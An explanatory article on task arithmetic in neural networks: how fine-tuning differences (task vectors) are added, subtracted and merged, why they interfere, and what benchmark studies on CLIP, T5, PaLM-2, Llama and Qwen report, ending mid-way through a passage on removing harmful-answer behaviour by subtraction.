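# Task arithmetic: adding, subtracting and merging fine-tuned models, and why the pieces interfere

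## What is a task vector?

A task vector is the difference between a neural network's weights after fine-tuning on a task and its weights before, with one number per weight. Task arithmetic adds and subtracts these vectors to change what a network does without training it again. Adding a task vector to a network tends to give it the fine-tuned skill, subtracting the vector tends to weaken that skill, and adding several vectors at once can produce one model with several skills. *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* (Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2022) named the method and introduced its basic operations. The method works surprisingly often, but it also fails, sometimes badly, and researchers disagree about why.

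### Weights, pre-training and fine-tuning

A neural network turns an input, such as an image or a piece of text, into an output through many rounds of multiplication and addition, with a simple non-linear step between rounds. The numbers it multiplies by are its weights. GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, has 175 billion of them. Training starts from random weights and repeatedly moves each one in the direction that lowers the loss, a measure of how wrong the outputs are.

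Developers usually train in two stages. Pre-training runs on a huge, general body of data and produces the base model. Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller set of examples for one job, such as writing code or recognising traffic signs, and produces a specialist. The specialist has the same architecture as the base model, so every weight in one has a counterpart in the other. If θ₀ stands for the base model's weights and θ₁ for the specialist's, the task vector is

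τ₁ = θ₁ − θ₀

A task vector changes a model's weights once, and the edited model then takes the same amount of compute to run as before. Steering vectors, by contrast, are added to a language model's internal activity while it runs.

### Addition, negation and analogy

Each operation builds a new vector and applies it to the base model, multiplied by a scaling coefficient λ:

- Addition: θ_new = θ₀ + λ(τ₁ + τ₂ + …)
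- Negation: θ_new = θ₀ − λτ₁
- Analogy: θ_new = θ₀ + λ(C + (B − A)), where A, B and C are task vectors

Adding a single task vector to the base model with λ = 1 gives back the fine-tuned model. A λ between 0 and 1 gives a model part of the way between the two, and negation moves from the base model in the opposite direction. Ilharco and colleagues chose λ by testing several values on held-out data, which had not been used in training. This small fitting step is the only part of the method that needs data.

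Analogy is the least obvious of the operations. Suppose someone wants a model that judges whether Yelp reviews are positive, but has sentiment labels only for Amazon reviews. Let A be the task vector from fine-tuning on text prediction with Amazon reviews, B the same for Yelp reviews, and C the vector from fine-tuning on Amazon sentiment. Then B − A is roughly the change from Amazon's language to Yelp's, and C + (B − A) should approximate the task vector for Yelp sentiment. Ilharco and colleagues reported gains from all these operations, though for this analogy they scaled the sentiment vector by a separate coefficient.

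### A model with four weights

Suppose a toy model has four weights, a, b, c and d. It takes a pair of numbers (p, q) and outputs a·p + b·q + c·d. The base model has weights (2, 1, 0, 0). Task 1 has one input, (1, 1), and task 2 has one input, (1, −1), so the base model outputs 3 on task 1 and 1 on task 2.

Now fine-tune twice. Specialist 1 ends at (3, 2, 0, 0) and outputs 5 on its task. Specialist 2 ends at (3, 0, 0, 0) and outputs 3 on its own. Take those outputs to be the right answers. The task vectors are

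τ₁ = (1, 1, 0, 0) and τ₂ = (1, −1, 0, 0)

Adding both with λ = 1 gives the weights (4, 1, 0, 0) and outputs of 5 on task 1 and 3 on task 2, the same as each specialist produces on its own task. With λ = 0.5, the weights are (3, 1, 0, 0) and the outputs are 4 and 2, half the improvement on each task. Negation is meant to remove one skill without affecting the other. Negating τ₁ gives (1, 0, 0, 0), which lowers the output on task 1 from 3 to 1 and leaves the output on task 2 at 1.

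Adding changes works well in the toy model partly because its last two weights, c and d, are zero. The output is then a plain weighted sum, so the effect of two weight changes together is the sum of their separate effects. Real networks multiply weights by weights across dozens of layers, so adding two good changes is not guaranteed to produce a good one.

### Why weights can be added at all

The standard explanation uses the loss landscape, in which each possible setting of the weights is a location and the loss there is its height. Training moves the weights downhill. If two trained networks lie in the same valley, the loss stays low along the straight line between them, and a mixture of their weights should work about as well as either network. Researchers call this property linear mode connectivity and measure its failure by the barrier, which is the highest error along the line minus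 the average error at its two ends.

In *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2019), Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues trained two copies of an image classifier on the same data in different random orders, then tested mixtures of their weights at 30 points along the line between them. When the copies trained separately from the very start, the mixtures did no better than random guessing for every network but the smallest. When the copies shared the early part of training before splitting, the mixtures did about as well as the copies themselves. The shared part was 3% of training for a small network on the CIFAR-10 image set and 20% for a larger network on the much bigger ImageNet set.

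Fine-tuning starts long after that point. In *What is being transferred in transfer learning?*, Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang (2020) found no barrier between two networks fine-tuned from the same pre-trained weights. They did find barriers between networks trained from random weights, even when both runs began from the same random weights. So the shared starting weights must already be well trained. The fine-tuned networks also stayed closer together. On one set of photographs, they ended 193 units apart in weight space, compared with 815 for the pair trained from scratch.

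Distance matters because of a simple bound, which Song and Zheng (2026), in *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models*, state for two models with weights θ₁ and θ₂:

loss at the midpoint − average loss of the two models ≤ (L/8) · ‖θ₁ − θ₂‖²

Here L is an upper limit on the curvature of the loss landscape. The bound on the damage grows with the square of the distance, so at equal curvature it is about 18 times looser for the pair trained from scratch than for the fine-tuned pair. *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) reports that the valley around a trained language model widens with scale. Random changes within the valley barely alter performance, while changes that leave it destroy the model's abilities. The paper also reports that the landscape stays steep in some directions at any scale, so a short step isn't necessarily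 safe.

Networks trained from separate random starts are also hard to merge because their neurons come in different orders. For example, a network with two hidden neurons can compute max(0, x) − max(0, −x), which equals x, using incoming weights (1, −1) and outgoing weights (1, −1). Swapping the neurons changes both sets of weights to (−1, 1) but leaves the function the same. Averaging the two versions makes every weight zero, so the merged network outputs 0 for every input. A layer of n neurons has n! such orderings, and nothing makes separate training runs arrive at the same one. In *Git Re-Basin*, Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa (2022) removed the barrier between two independently trained image classifiers by reordering the neurons of one to match the other's, though they also give a counterexample showing that reordering is not always enough. Models fine-tuned from the same base mostly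 avoid this problem because fine-tuning changes each neuron only slightly and keeps the neurons in the same order.

All this supports merging, but less than accounts of the method often suggest. Frankle and colleagues and Neyshabur and colleagues mixed networks trained on the same task. Two specialists for different tasks have no common loss to keep low, and moving from one to the other may steadily worsen performance on the first one's task. The midpoint between two specialists is θ₀ + ½(τ₁ + τ₂). The full sum, with λ = 1, is at the far corner of the parallelogram that the two task vectors span, so low loss along the line between the specialists is also no evidence of low loss at the sum.

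A different argument does support adding two task vectors, at least for very short fine-tuning. Suppose each specialist takes a single training step of size η, computed on its whole dataset. Its task vector is then −η times the gradient of its loss at θ₀, the gradient being the direction of steepest increase. Gradients add, so τ₁ + τ₂ is exactly the step that training on both tasks together would have taken. Crisostomi (2026), in *Model Merging*, proves this and shows that with more steps the two differ by an amount of order η², which depends on the curvature of the losses. They differ because, after the first step, each specialist computes its gradients at different weights from those joint training would have reached. The proof covers plain gradient descent, but most fine-tuning uses more elaborate optimisers.

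### Weight averaging and model soups

Weight averaging is older than task vectors. Classical Polyak averaging takes the mean of successive snapshots of the weights from one training run. In 2018, Izmailov and colleagues showed that a version of it helps deep networks generalise.

*Model soups* (Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) extended the idea to separate fine-tuning runs. Practitioners commonly fine-tune a model many times with different settings and keep only the best result. Wortsman and colleagues instead averaged the models' weights. A uniform soup averages all the models, while a greedy soup goes through them from best to worst and adds each one only if accuracy on held-out data does not fall. With 72 fine-tuned copies of CLIP, a model that links images and text, the best single copy scored 80.38% on ImageNet, the uniform soup 79.97% and the greedy soup 81.03%. A greedy soup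 of larger models reached 90.94%, a record at the time.

A uniform soup, the average of n fine-tuned models, equals θ₀ + (1/n)(τ₁ + … + τₙ), which is task-vector addition with λ fixed at 1/n. Wortsman and colleagues found that averaging two models helped more when their displacements from the common start were closer to perpendicular. Ilharco and colleagues combined models fine-tuned on different tasks, let λ vary, and allowed subtraction. They found that task vectors from different tasks are nearly perpendicular, and guessed that this is why the vectors add with so little interference.

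### LoRA

Many of the specialists in later experiments come from LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which Hu, Shen and colleagues introduced in *LoRA* (2021) to fine-tune models with fewer resources. LoRA freezes the base weights and, for each weight matrix W that it adapts, learns two thin matrices, U and V, and uses W + UV in place of W. For a square matrix 12,288 numbers wide, the size in GPT-3, full fine-tuning adjusts about 151 million numbers, while LoRA with thin matrices four numbers across adjusts about 98,000. In one setup, LoRA cut the file for each GPT-3 specialist from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. The product UV, times a fixed constant, is the task vector for that matrix. Hu and colleagues already proposed switching tasks by subtracting one product and adding another. Merging two LoRA specialists requires adding their products, because adding the thin matrices first gives (U₁ + U₂)(V₁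 + V₂), which contains the unwanted cross terms U₁V₂ and U₂V₁.

### Three things called interference

When a merged model disappoints, researchers usually blame interference, and they do not all mean the same thing by it.

*TIES-Merging* (Yadav, Tam and colleagues, 2023) describes two forms of interference that are visible in the weights. The main one is sign conflict, where one task vector raises a weight and another lowers it, so the changes cancel. The other is dilution, where a change that matters to one task shrinks when it is averaged with negligible changes from the others.

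Ortiz-Jimenez, Favero and Frossard (2023), in *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space*, look at the model's outputs instead. They require that a task vector change the outputs only on inputs from its own task, a property they call weight disentanglement. A vector has a side effect if applying it by itself changes the outputs on another task's inputs.

Zhu, Li and Cai (2026), in *When Do Task Vectors Interfere?*, also look at outputs, and compare the merged model with a prediction. They take the change that each vector causes alone, add the two changes, and see how far the merged model departs from the total. Writing f for the model's output, the departure is

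f(θ₀ + τ₁ + τ₂) − f(θ₀ + τ₁) − f(θ₀ + τ₂) + f(θ₀)

This is the interaction. If it is zero, the merged model does what its parts do separately, for better or worse. (The formal condition of Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues is strict enough to forbid interaction as well as side effects.)

In the toy model, each of these can occur without the other two. The base model is (2, 1, 0, 0) throughout, λ is 1, and we again treat the specialists' outputs as the right answers.

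| What is present | τ₁ | τ₂ | Right answers, tasks 1 and 2 | Merged model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign conflict only | (1, 1, 0, 0) | (1, −1, 0, 0) | 5 and 3 | 5 and 3 |
| Side effects only | (1, 0, 0, 0) | (0, −2, 0, 0) | 4 and 3 | 2 and 4 |
| Interaction only | (1, 0, 1, 0) | (0, 1, 0, 1) | 3 and 2 | 4 and 3 |

The row with only a sign conflict is the earlier worked example. The two vectors change b in opposite directions and these changes cancel completely, yet the merge is perfect. Removing the conflict by deleting τ₂'s change to b would halve the improvement on task 2. Perpendicular vectors can also have sign conflicts. If two perpendicular vectors both change some of the same weights, they must disagree in sign on at least one of them, because otherwise the products of their changes could not sum to zero.

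In the row with side effects, the vectors change different weights, so their signs can't conflict. But τ₂ alone lowers the output on task 1 by 2, which outweighs the gain of 1 from τ₁. The merged model is therefore further from the right answer on task 1 than the base model was.

For the interaction row, let task 1 be the input (1, 0) and task 2 the input (0, 1). Each vector improves its own task and leaves the other unchanged. One vector also sets c to 1, and the other sets d to 1. Neither change affects the output while the other weight is zero, but adding both vectors makes the product c·d equal to 1, so both outputs are too high by 1. Testing each specialist on the other's task before merging would reveal the side effects in the row above, but not this error, which appears only when both vectors are in the model.

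## How well does adding task vectors combine skills?

Adding task vectors from a few specialists trained on separate tasks can produce one model that nearly matches each of them on its own task. Results get worse with more specialists, a weaker base model, or specialists collected from the internet. A merged model can look excellent compared with its base model but disappointing compared with its best specialist.

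### Eight image tasks

Ilharco and colleagues first tested addition on CLIP models of three sizes. They fine-tuned specialists for eight image tasks: recognising car models, textures, traffic signs, handwritten digits, house numbers, everyday scenes and two kinds of images taken from above. They then added the task vectors in every combination. Because some tasks are harder than others, they measured normalised accuracy, which is the merged model's accuracy on a task divided by the specialist's. A score of 100% means the merged model does as well as the specialist.

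Pairs of task vectors reached 98.9% on average. With all eight vectors, the best merged model reached 91.2%, so the shortfall grew from about 1% to about 9%. Ilharco and colleagues report that average accuracy still rises as more vectors are added, when measured across all eight tasks, including those whose vectors are missing from the merge. Each new vector raises accuracy on its own task well above the base model's level, and this gain outweighs the losses on the other tasks.

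Normalised accuracy makes merging look better than it is, because the base model can already do the tasks to some extent. The largest CLIP model averaged 64.8% on the eight tasks before fine-tuning, and its specialists averaged 94.0%, so the base model's normalised accuracy is already about 69%. A stricter measure is the share of the specialists' improvement over the base model that the merged model keeps. A merge with 91.2% normalised accuracy keeps roughly 72% of that improvement if the base is the largest CLIP model, and 81% if it is the smallest, which is less accurate before fine-tuning.

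Some loss is unsurprising, since single task vectors already have side effects. For the smallest CLIP model, the specialists averaged 48.2% on ImageNet, compared with 63.4% for the base model. For the largest, the drop was much smaller, from 75.5% to 72.6%. ImageNet was not one of the eight merged tasks, though, and we can't tell from a merged model's accuracy how much of its shortfall comes from side effects and how much from interaction between task vectors.

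### Borrowed vectors and analogies

A task vector can also improve a skill that a model already has. Ilharco and colleagues fine-tuned T5, a language model from Google, on four tests of language understanding. They found 427 other fine-tuned models with matching weights on Hugging Face, a public site for sharing models. They added each one's task vector to their own fine-tuned models, then used held-out data to pick the best vector and scaling coefficient for each test. The average score rose from 78.1 to 78.6, with gains between 0.2 and 0.8 points on the individual tests. This is a small improvement for a search through 427 candidates, and it gives little indication of how a typical borrowed vector would perform.

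The analogy experiments were more ambitious, because they could work only if the difference between two task vectors was meaningful by itself. In the Yelp example from the previous section, a mid-sized T5 model trained only on Amazon sentiment scored 92.3% on Yelp reviews. The analogy raised this to 93.0%, and training on labelled Yelp reviews gave 93.4%. Ilharco and colleagues ran the experiment in both directions with three sizes of T5. In each case, the analogy closed between 20% and 79% of the gap to a model trained on the target labels. The gap was never wider than 2.5 points, however, because a model trained on Amazon reviews already classifies Yelp reviews well.

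Ilharco and colleagues built a second set of analogies from photographs and sketches of 125 kinds of object that appear both in ImageNet and in a collection of human drawings. They split the 125 kinds into two halves, which gave four groups: photographs and sketches of each half. If sketches of the second half are scarce, the analogy starts with the task vector for sketches of the first half, adds the vector for photographs of the second half, and subtracts the vector for photographs of the first. This improved accuracy on the scarce group, averaged over the four choices of scarce group and three CLIP models, even with no examples from that group.

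### Nearly perpendicular vectors

The nearly perpendicular task vectors in the previous section came from these image tasks. Ilharco and colleagues measured the angles by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors in the same direction and 0 for perpendicular ones. The pairs furthest from perpendicular were among handwritten digits, house numbers and traffic signs, which all involve reading digits.

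The exceptions show that related tasks change the weights in related ways. The near-zero values are less informative, because two unrelated directions in a space with millions of dimensions are almost always nearly perpendicular, with a cosine near 0. A cosine near 0 also doesn't guarantee a good merge. All three pairs of vectors in the previous section's table are exactly perpendicular, including the pair with side effects and the pair with interaction.

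### Bigger models and more specialists

The early experiments used models with fewer than a billion weights. Yadav, Vu and colleagues (2024), in *What Matters for Model Merging at Scale?*, tested addition on PaLM-2, a Google language model, at sizes from 1 billion to 64 billion weights. At each size, they started from two versions of the model, one only pre-trained and one also tuned to follow instructions. They trained eight specialists from each version, for tasks such as summarising, answering questions and detecting paraphrases. They then merged two, four, six or eight specialists at a time using four methods, for 384 merges in all.

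Larger models merged better, with few exceptions, and the base model mattered a great deal. For models with 8 billion weights and the pre-trained base, merging eight specialists instead of two cut the merged model's performance from 66% of the specialists' level to 39%. With the instruction-tuned base, it fell only from 91% to 86%. Yadav and colleagues suggest that instruction tuning increases weight disentanglement, but they did not measure it. A simpler explanation for part of the difference could be that an instruction-tuned model can already do many of these tasks to some extent, so its normalised score starts higher, as with CLIP.

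Yadav and colleagues also compared the merged models with the base model on tasks that none of the specialists had trained for, and most merged models did better. The 64-billion-weight pre-trained model gained about 30%, which they attribute to its weak performance before merging. With the two largest instruction-tuned models, results on unseen tasks kept improving as more specialists were added. Merges of more than six specialists beat a single model trained on all of the specialists' eight tasks together. Merging can therefore lose some of each specialist's skill and still make a model better at new tasks.

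The four merging methods performed almost identically on the largest instruction-tuned model. Simple averaging did as well as TIES, which discards small changes and resolves sign conflicts before averaging.

### Specialists found in the wild

Yadav and colleagues trained their specialists on clearly separate tasks, but public collections hold many fine-tuned copies of the same model with overlapping or conflicting purposes. In *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models*, Hitit, Girrbach and Akata (2026) used four base models with 3 to 8 billion weights, two from Meta's Llama 3 family and two from Alibaba's Qwen3 family, and collected twelve public specialists for each. The set for the smallest Llama model includes specialists in maths, coding, safety, home automation and evaluating offers on the television show *Shark Tank*.

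They merged fifteen random sets each of two, four, six, eight and ten specialists, and also merged all twelve. They scored the merged models on sixteen standard benchmarks covering common sense, science, medicine and reasoning. Besides task arithmetic and TIES, they tested Model Stock, which pulls the average of the specialists back towards the base model when their changes point in different directions. The other three methods split each layer's change into separate directions. TSV-Merge makes the specialists' main directions perpendicular, Iso-C gives all directions equal strength, and Subspace Boosting, applied on top of either task arithmetic or TIES, strengthens the weakest directions.

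The table gives the average change in accuracy relative to the base model, in percentage points, across the four base models.

| Method | Two specialists | Six | Twelve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task arithmetic | −0.02 | +0.74 | +1.02 |
| Task arithmetic with Subspace Boosting | −4.52 | −0.37 | +1.07 |
| TIES | +0.11 | +0.18 | +0.13 |
| TIES with Subspace Boosting | +0.06 | +0.31 | +0.36 |
| Model Stock | +0.02 | +0.09 | +0.13 |
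| TSV-Merge | −1.41 | −2.04 | −2.36 |
| Iso-C | −0.47 | −1.97 | −5.36 |

Plain task arithmetic, the oldest and simplest method, was the only one that reliably produced more than small gains. Every merge of six or more specialists beat its base model, even though only a quarter of the specialists beat the base on these benchmarks and, on average, they scored 1.11 points lower. Averaging probably helps because it shrinks the harmful changes unique to each specialist while keeping the improvements that several of them share.

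The study's version of task arithmetic averages the task vectors, dividing their sum by the number of specialists. With a scaling coefficient of 1, this gives the uniform soup described in the previous section. When Hitit and colleagues used a plain sum instead, accuracy fell quickly as the coefficient rose. With averaging, accuracy hardly changed for coefficients between 0.1 and 1.9, but dropped sharply at 10.

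The two versions produce the same family of models on different scales, although the paper presents this as a difference in robustness. With twelve specialists, a sum with a coefficient of 0.1 is the same model as an average with a coefficient of 1.2, and a sum with a coefficient of 1 is an average with a coefficient of 12. Both tests therefore suggest that a short step from the base model is safe but a long one is not. The damage occurred even though the task vectors were mostly close to perpendicular. No two had a cosine much above 0.1, except in the larger Llama model, where one pair had a cosine of 0.52.

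The result for TIES also depended on the scaling coefficient. In the preprint of *A Systematic Study of Model Merging Techniques in Large Language Models* (Hitit, Girrbach and Akata, 2025), TIES lost 4.32 points with twelve specialists. In the journal version, with a coefficient of 0.1, it gained 0.13 points, while the results for plain task arithmetic and Model Stock stayed the same. The original loss looked like merge collapse but was largely due to the scaling coefficient. The same may be true of TSV-Merge and Iso-C, which both ran with a coefficient of 1 and moved the weights much further than task arithmetic did. The journal version includes no search over their coefficients. Hitit and colleagues also tuned coefficients on the same benchmarks that they used for the final scores, whereas Ilharco and colleagues used held-out data.

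A more basic limit of this study is that its sixteen benchmarks measure general ability. None of them tests whether the merged model can still control a house or evaluate an offer on *Shark Tank*. In a smaller experiment that comes closer to testing combined skills, Hitit and colleagues merged three medical and three maths specialists of each Qwen3 model and tested the results on both subjects. With the larger model, the merge of all six did almost exactly as well on each subject as a merge of only that subject's three specialists. Adding a second subject therefore reduced performance very little, at least when averaging kept every change small.

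### Gain over the base, gain over the best

Anyone with twelve specialists could use the best one instead of merging them, so Hitit and colleagues also compared each merged model with a reference specialist, which they describe as the best of the twelve. The next table shows the results of merging all twelve with task arithmetic.

| Base model | Base accuracy | Reference specialist | Merge minus base | Merge minus reference | Specialists that beat the reference |
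|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 50.3 | 50.4 | +0.89 | +0.82 | 2 of 12 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 56.9 | 59.0 | +1.56 | −0.58 | 2 of 12 |
| Qwen3, 4 billion | 55.3 | 54.5 | +0.88 | +1.72 | 9 of 12 |
| Qwen3, 8 billion | 58.8 | 58.1 | +0.74 | +1.49 | 8 of 12 |

The larger Llama model shows how far the measures can disagree. Its merge has the biggest gain over the base model of the four, but it is the only one that loses to the reference specialist, so the specialist already available was a better choice. The merge reaches about 99% of the specialist's accuracy, but this mostly reflects how little the specialist had improved on the base model, which reaches 96% by the same measure.

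The last column shows that the reference specialist, supposedly the best of the twelve, is not the strongest in any row. At least two specialists beat it in every row, and nine do for the smaller Qwen3 model. The merges' advantage over the true best specialist must therefore be smaller than the table suggests, and may not exist. For the larger Llama model, the merge must trail the true best specialist by more than 0.58 points. Hitit and colleagues' claim that task arithmetic usually beats every specialist is much less secure than their finding that it beats the base model.

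Even a correct comparison with the best specialist on average can hide losses on individual tasks. That specialist need not be the best at any particular task, so a merged model could beat its average score while losing to each task's own specialist. Normalised accuracy reveals these losses because it compares the merged model with the specialist for each task, but it can't show whether merging improved on the base model.

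### Merging compared with joint training

When the training data for every task is available, the natural alternative to merging is to train one model on all of it. Studies of merged agents trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts, rarely compare the two approaches. The specialist models they merge usually come from different developers, whose data can't be pooled.

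In *When Model Merging Rivals Joint Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning*, McClendon (2026) made the comparison with the larger Qwen3 model and AppWorld, a benchmark of everyday digital tasks in simulated apps. McClendon used LoRA to train one specialist on the easiest tasks, another on tasks of medium difficulty, and a third model on both sets. McClendon then merged the two specialists with TIES and with RAM+, but did not test plain addition. RAM+ averages the changes to weights that both specialists altered and amplifies the changes to weights that only one altered.

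On 168 new tasks, the base model completed 11, the specialists 21 and 23, the merged models 24 and 26, and the jointly trained model 27. None of the differences between the trained models was statistically significant. This is weak evidence that merging and joint training work equally well, because the test had little power to detect a difference. No model completed more than one of the 63 hardest tasks, and McClendon trained each model only once. The specialists also had similar abilities before merging, since the one trained on medium tasks did almost as well on the easiest tasks as the one trained on easy tasks.

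The jointly trained model and the RAM+ merge had similar totals but succeeded on largely different tasks. The joint model completed 14 tasks that the merge failed, the merge completed 13 that the joint model failed, and both completed another 13. Two joint training runs might differ just as much, but one run isn't enough to tell.

Merging looks worse when models get partial credit. AppWorld checks each task with several automatic tests, and the average share a model passes is a finer measure than whether it completes the whole task. The jointly trained model scored 0.539 and the medium-difficulty specialist 0.523, both significantly better than the merged models at 0.446 and 0.459. The easy-task specialist scored 0.379, so the merged models were close to the two specialists' average of 0.451. McClendon warns against treating this as proof of lost capability, since the ranking changes with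 the measure. By partial credit, though, using the medium-difficulty specialist alone would have been better than merging the two.

McClendon found that the two specialists' task vectors were nearly perpendicular, with a cosine between 0.06 and 0.10. The cosine was below 0.0001 for random LoRA changes of the same shape and about 0.8 for two stages of the same training run. The specialists had therefore learned a little in common, and the overlap grew during training. Where both had changed the same weight, the changes had the same sign 51.9% of the time, barely more than chance. McClendon argues that this left TIES and RAM+ with little shared structure to use, so both ended up close to plain averaging.

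### Merging in released models

Song and Zheng, who work on language models at Tencent, call merging a mainstream part of language-model development and note that merged models have topped public leaderboards. There is less evidence about particular products. Yadav and colleagues report that developers used merging to build Meta's Llama 3 and Google's Gemma 2. They cite both as examples of combining versions of a model that differ in data, settings or stage of training, which is closer to a model soup than to adding separate skills.

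Hitit and colleagues cite Cohere's report on Command A, a language model for businesses, as evidence that a merged model can keep much of the performance of the specialist models it combines, in their own domains, without surpassing them. They also mention the Granite embedding models, which turn text into lists of numbers for search. Granite's developers merged models trained for different objectives and used the merged model's outputs to train another model.

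## What does subtracting a task vector remove?

Subtracting a task vector can sharply weaken a behaviour with little harm to the model's other abilities. But the vector also includes other things the model learned in fine-tuning, and subtraction removes those too. There are also reasons to doubt that subtraction erases knowledge rather than making the model less likely to use it.

Subtracting a task vector extrapolates along the line from the fine-tuned model through the base model and past it. To make a language model less toxic, for example, a developer fine-tunes a copy of it on toxic text and subtracts the resulting task vector from the original model's weights. The method assumes that if moving the weights in one direction strengthens a behaviour, moving them equally far in the opposite direction weakens it.

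### Forgetting an image task

Ilharco and colleagues tested negation on the same eight image tasks and three CLIP models they used for addition. They subtracted one task vector at a time, then measured accuracy on that vector's task and, to check for side effects, on ImageNet. For comparison, they also tried a random vector with the same length as the task vector in every layer, and gradient ascent, which trains on the target task but changes the weights to raise the loss. The table gives average accuracy for the largest CLIP model.

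| Model | Target task | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 64.8% | 75.5% |
| Specialist | 94.0% | 72.6% |
| Negated task vector | 19.0% | 72.9% |
| Random vector | 60.9% | 72.9% |
| Gradient ascent | 3.9% | 16.3% |

The random vector and the negated task vector both lowered ImageNet accuracy by 2.6 points. But the random vector lowered accuracy on the target task by only 3.9 points, while the negated task vector lowered it by 45.8. The large drop on the target task therefore depends on the direction of the task vector, not just on disturbing the weights.

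The loss on ImageNet is small partly because of how Ilharco and colleagues chose the scaling coefficient. They tried values from 0 to 1 and kept the largest one that preserved at least 95% of the base model's ImageNet accuracy. The drop in target-task accuracy within that limit is therefore the more informative result.

The comparison with gradient ascent is less fair, because that method had no scaling coefficient to limit how much it changed the weights. When Ilharco and colleagues applied only part of that change, they got a better trade-off between forgetting and ImageNet accuracy than negation gave. Gradient ascent scored terribly in the table mostly because it changed the weights too much.

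Results also varied widely between tasks. Accuracy on handwritten digits fell from 76.4% to 2.7%, but accuracy on everyday scenes fell only from 68.3% to 50.8%. Tasks that gained more accuracy from fine-tuning tended to lose more from negation. Ilharco and colleagues also tested whether accuracy on scenes fell less because scenes overlap with ImageNet's categories, but removing the overlapping categories from the ImageNet test made little difference.

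People often want to remove a behaviour that a model already shows strongly. The model then has little left to learn from fine-tuning on that behaviour, so the task vector gives a less clear direction to reverse. For such cases, Ilharco and colleagues suggest adding a vector obtained by gradient ascent instead.

The negated model scored 2.7% on handwritten digits, whereas a model that could no longer tell the ten digits apart would still be right about 10% of the time. The negated model's answers must therefore still depend on which digit is in the image. In this case, at least, negation steered the model away from the right answer without removing all the information needed to find it.

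### Less toxic text

For language, Ilharco and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 Large, an OpenAI model from 2019, on highly toxic internet comments and subtracted the resulting vector. They then generated 1,000 pieces of text from each model and counted how many an automatic classifier judged toxic. They also measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better, on Wikipedia articles.

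| Model | Toxic generations | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 4.8% | 16.4 |
| Fine-tuned on toxic text | 57% | 16.6 |
| Negated task vector | 0.8% | 16.9 |
| Fine-tuned on non-toxic text | 1.8% | 17.2 |
| Random vector | 4.8% | 16.4 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.0% | over 10 billion |

Gradient ascent eliminated toxic text by destroying the model's ability to write. Negation produced 8 toxic outputs, slightly fewer than the 18 from fine-tuning on non-toxic comments. As in the image experiments, Ilharco and colleagues limited the damage to the model. They used the largest coefficient that kept perplexity within 0.5 of the base model's, and the negated model is right at that limit.

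Negation worked less well on smaller models. In GPT-2 Small, it reduced toxic generations from 3.7% to 2.5%, while a random vector reduced them to 3.2%. With 1,000 samples per model, chance could explain those differences. *Task Vector Bases* (Zeng, He and colleagues, 2025) lists later uses of negation, including reducing social bias, untruthful answers and hallucinations.

### Subtraction is not always the mirror of addition

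For a small enough step, a model's output changes almost in proportion to the step. Iurada, Ciccone and Tommasi (2025), in *Efficient Model Editing with Task-Localized Sparse Fine-Tuning*, write this approximation as

f(x, θ₀ + λτ) ≈ f(x, θ₀) + λ τ·∇f(x, θ₀)

Here x is an input, and ∇f measures how strongly each weight affects the output. Replacing λ with −λ reverses the change exactly. But the next term in the full expansion depends on λ², so it has the same sign in both directions and grows faster than the first term as the step gets longer.

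A model with one weight, w, and output w² shows the consequence. The base model has w = 1, so it outputs 1. Suppose fine-tuning increases w, which increases the unwanted output.

| Size of step | Output after adding | Output after subtracting |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.21 | 0.81 |
| 1 | 4 | 0 |
| 2 | 9 | 1 |
| 3 | 16 | 4 |

With a step of 0.1, addition raises the output by 0.21 and subtraction lowers it by 0.19, so the effects are nearly equal and opposite. With a step of 2, subtraction has no effect, and with a step of 3, it raises the output instead of lowering it. Choosing the largest coefficient that the control task permits could therefore overshoot, because a smaller one might remove more of the behaviour.

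When adding and subtracting τ don't change the output by equal and opposite amounts, τ and −τ interact. The formula from the first section gives their interaction as 2f(θ₀) − f(θ₀ + τ) − f(θ₀ − τ), which is zero exactly when the two changes in output cancel. In the one-weight model, the interaction is −0.02 for a step of 0.1 and −18 for a step of 3.

In practice, the steps can be large. *Not All Tokens Are Meant to Be Forgotten* (2025) describes a common recipe for language models, which is to fine-tune on the unwanted data until the model overfits, then subtract the whole task vector. Testing a specialist and flipping the sign of its side effects doesn't reliably predict the side effects of negation. The largest CLIP specialists lost 2.9 points on ImageNet, and the negated models lost 2.6 points instead of gaining accuracy. The outputs may still have changed linearly, since shifting them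 in either direction can make a correct answer wrong.

Subtracting a task vector can have side effects even in a perfectly linear model. In the approximation above, a task vector leaves the output for an unrelated input unchanged only if τ·∇f is zero for that input. Iurada and colleagues try to approximate this condition by fine-tuning only the weights that affect the base model's outputs least. These weights are largely the same across tasks. When they used one task's data to find the least sensitive 10% of weights and deleted them, accuracy on the other tasks barely changed. They report that training only such weights improves both addition and negation.

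### What else fine-tuning teaches

Fine-tuning on toxic comments also teaches a model the length, layout and usual topics of internet comments. Fine-tuning on questions and answers also strengthens its tendency to follow instructions. A task vector contains all the changes from fine-tuning, so subtracting it may damage useful behaviour as well as the target behaviour.

Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Layer-Aware Task Arithmetic*, tried to separate a task from instruction following. Their method, LATA, compares three versions of a model: the original, a version tuned to follow instructions, and a specialist made from the instruction-tuned version. It has four steps:

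1. Subtract the original from the instruction-tuned model to get an instruction vector.
2. Subtract the original from the specialist to get a combined vector, which includes both instruction following and the task.
3. Measure the cosine similarity between these two vectors in each layer.
4. Take the ordinary task vector, which is the specialist minus the instruction-tuned model, and shrink or delete it in the layers where the similarity is high.

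To test forgetting, Chen and colleagues took an "uncensored" version of Llama 3, fine-tuned to refuse fewer harmful requests. They subtracted its task vector from five other Llama 3 models, adapted to Traditional Chinese, Japanese, German, Russian and Thai. They subtracted it only in layers where the similarity was below 0.95, which was about 10% of the layers. GPT-4 then rated the models' answers to 330 harmful questions from 1 to 5 (most harmful).

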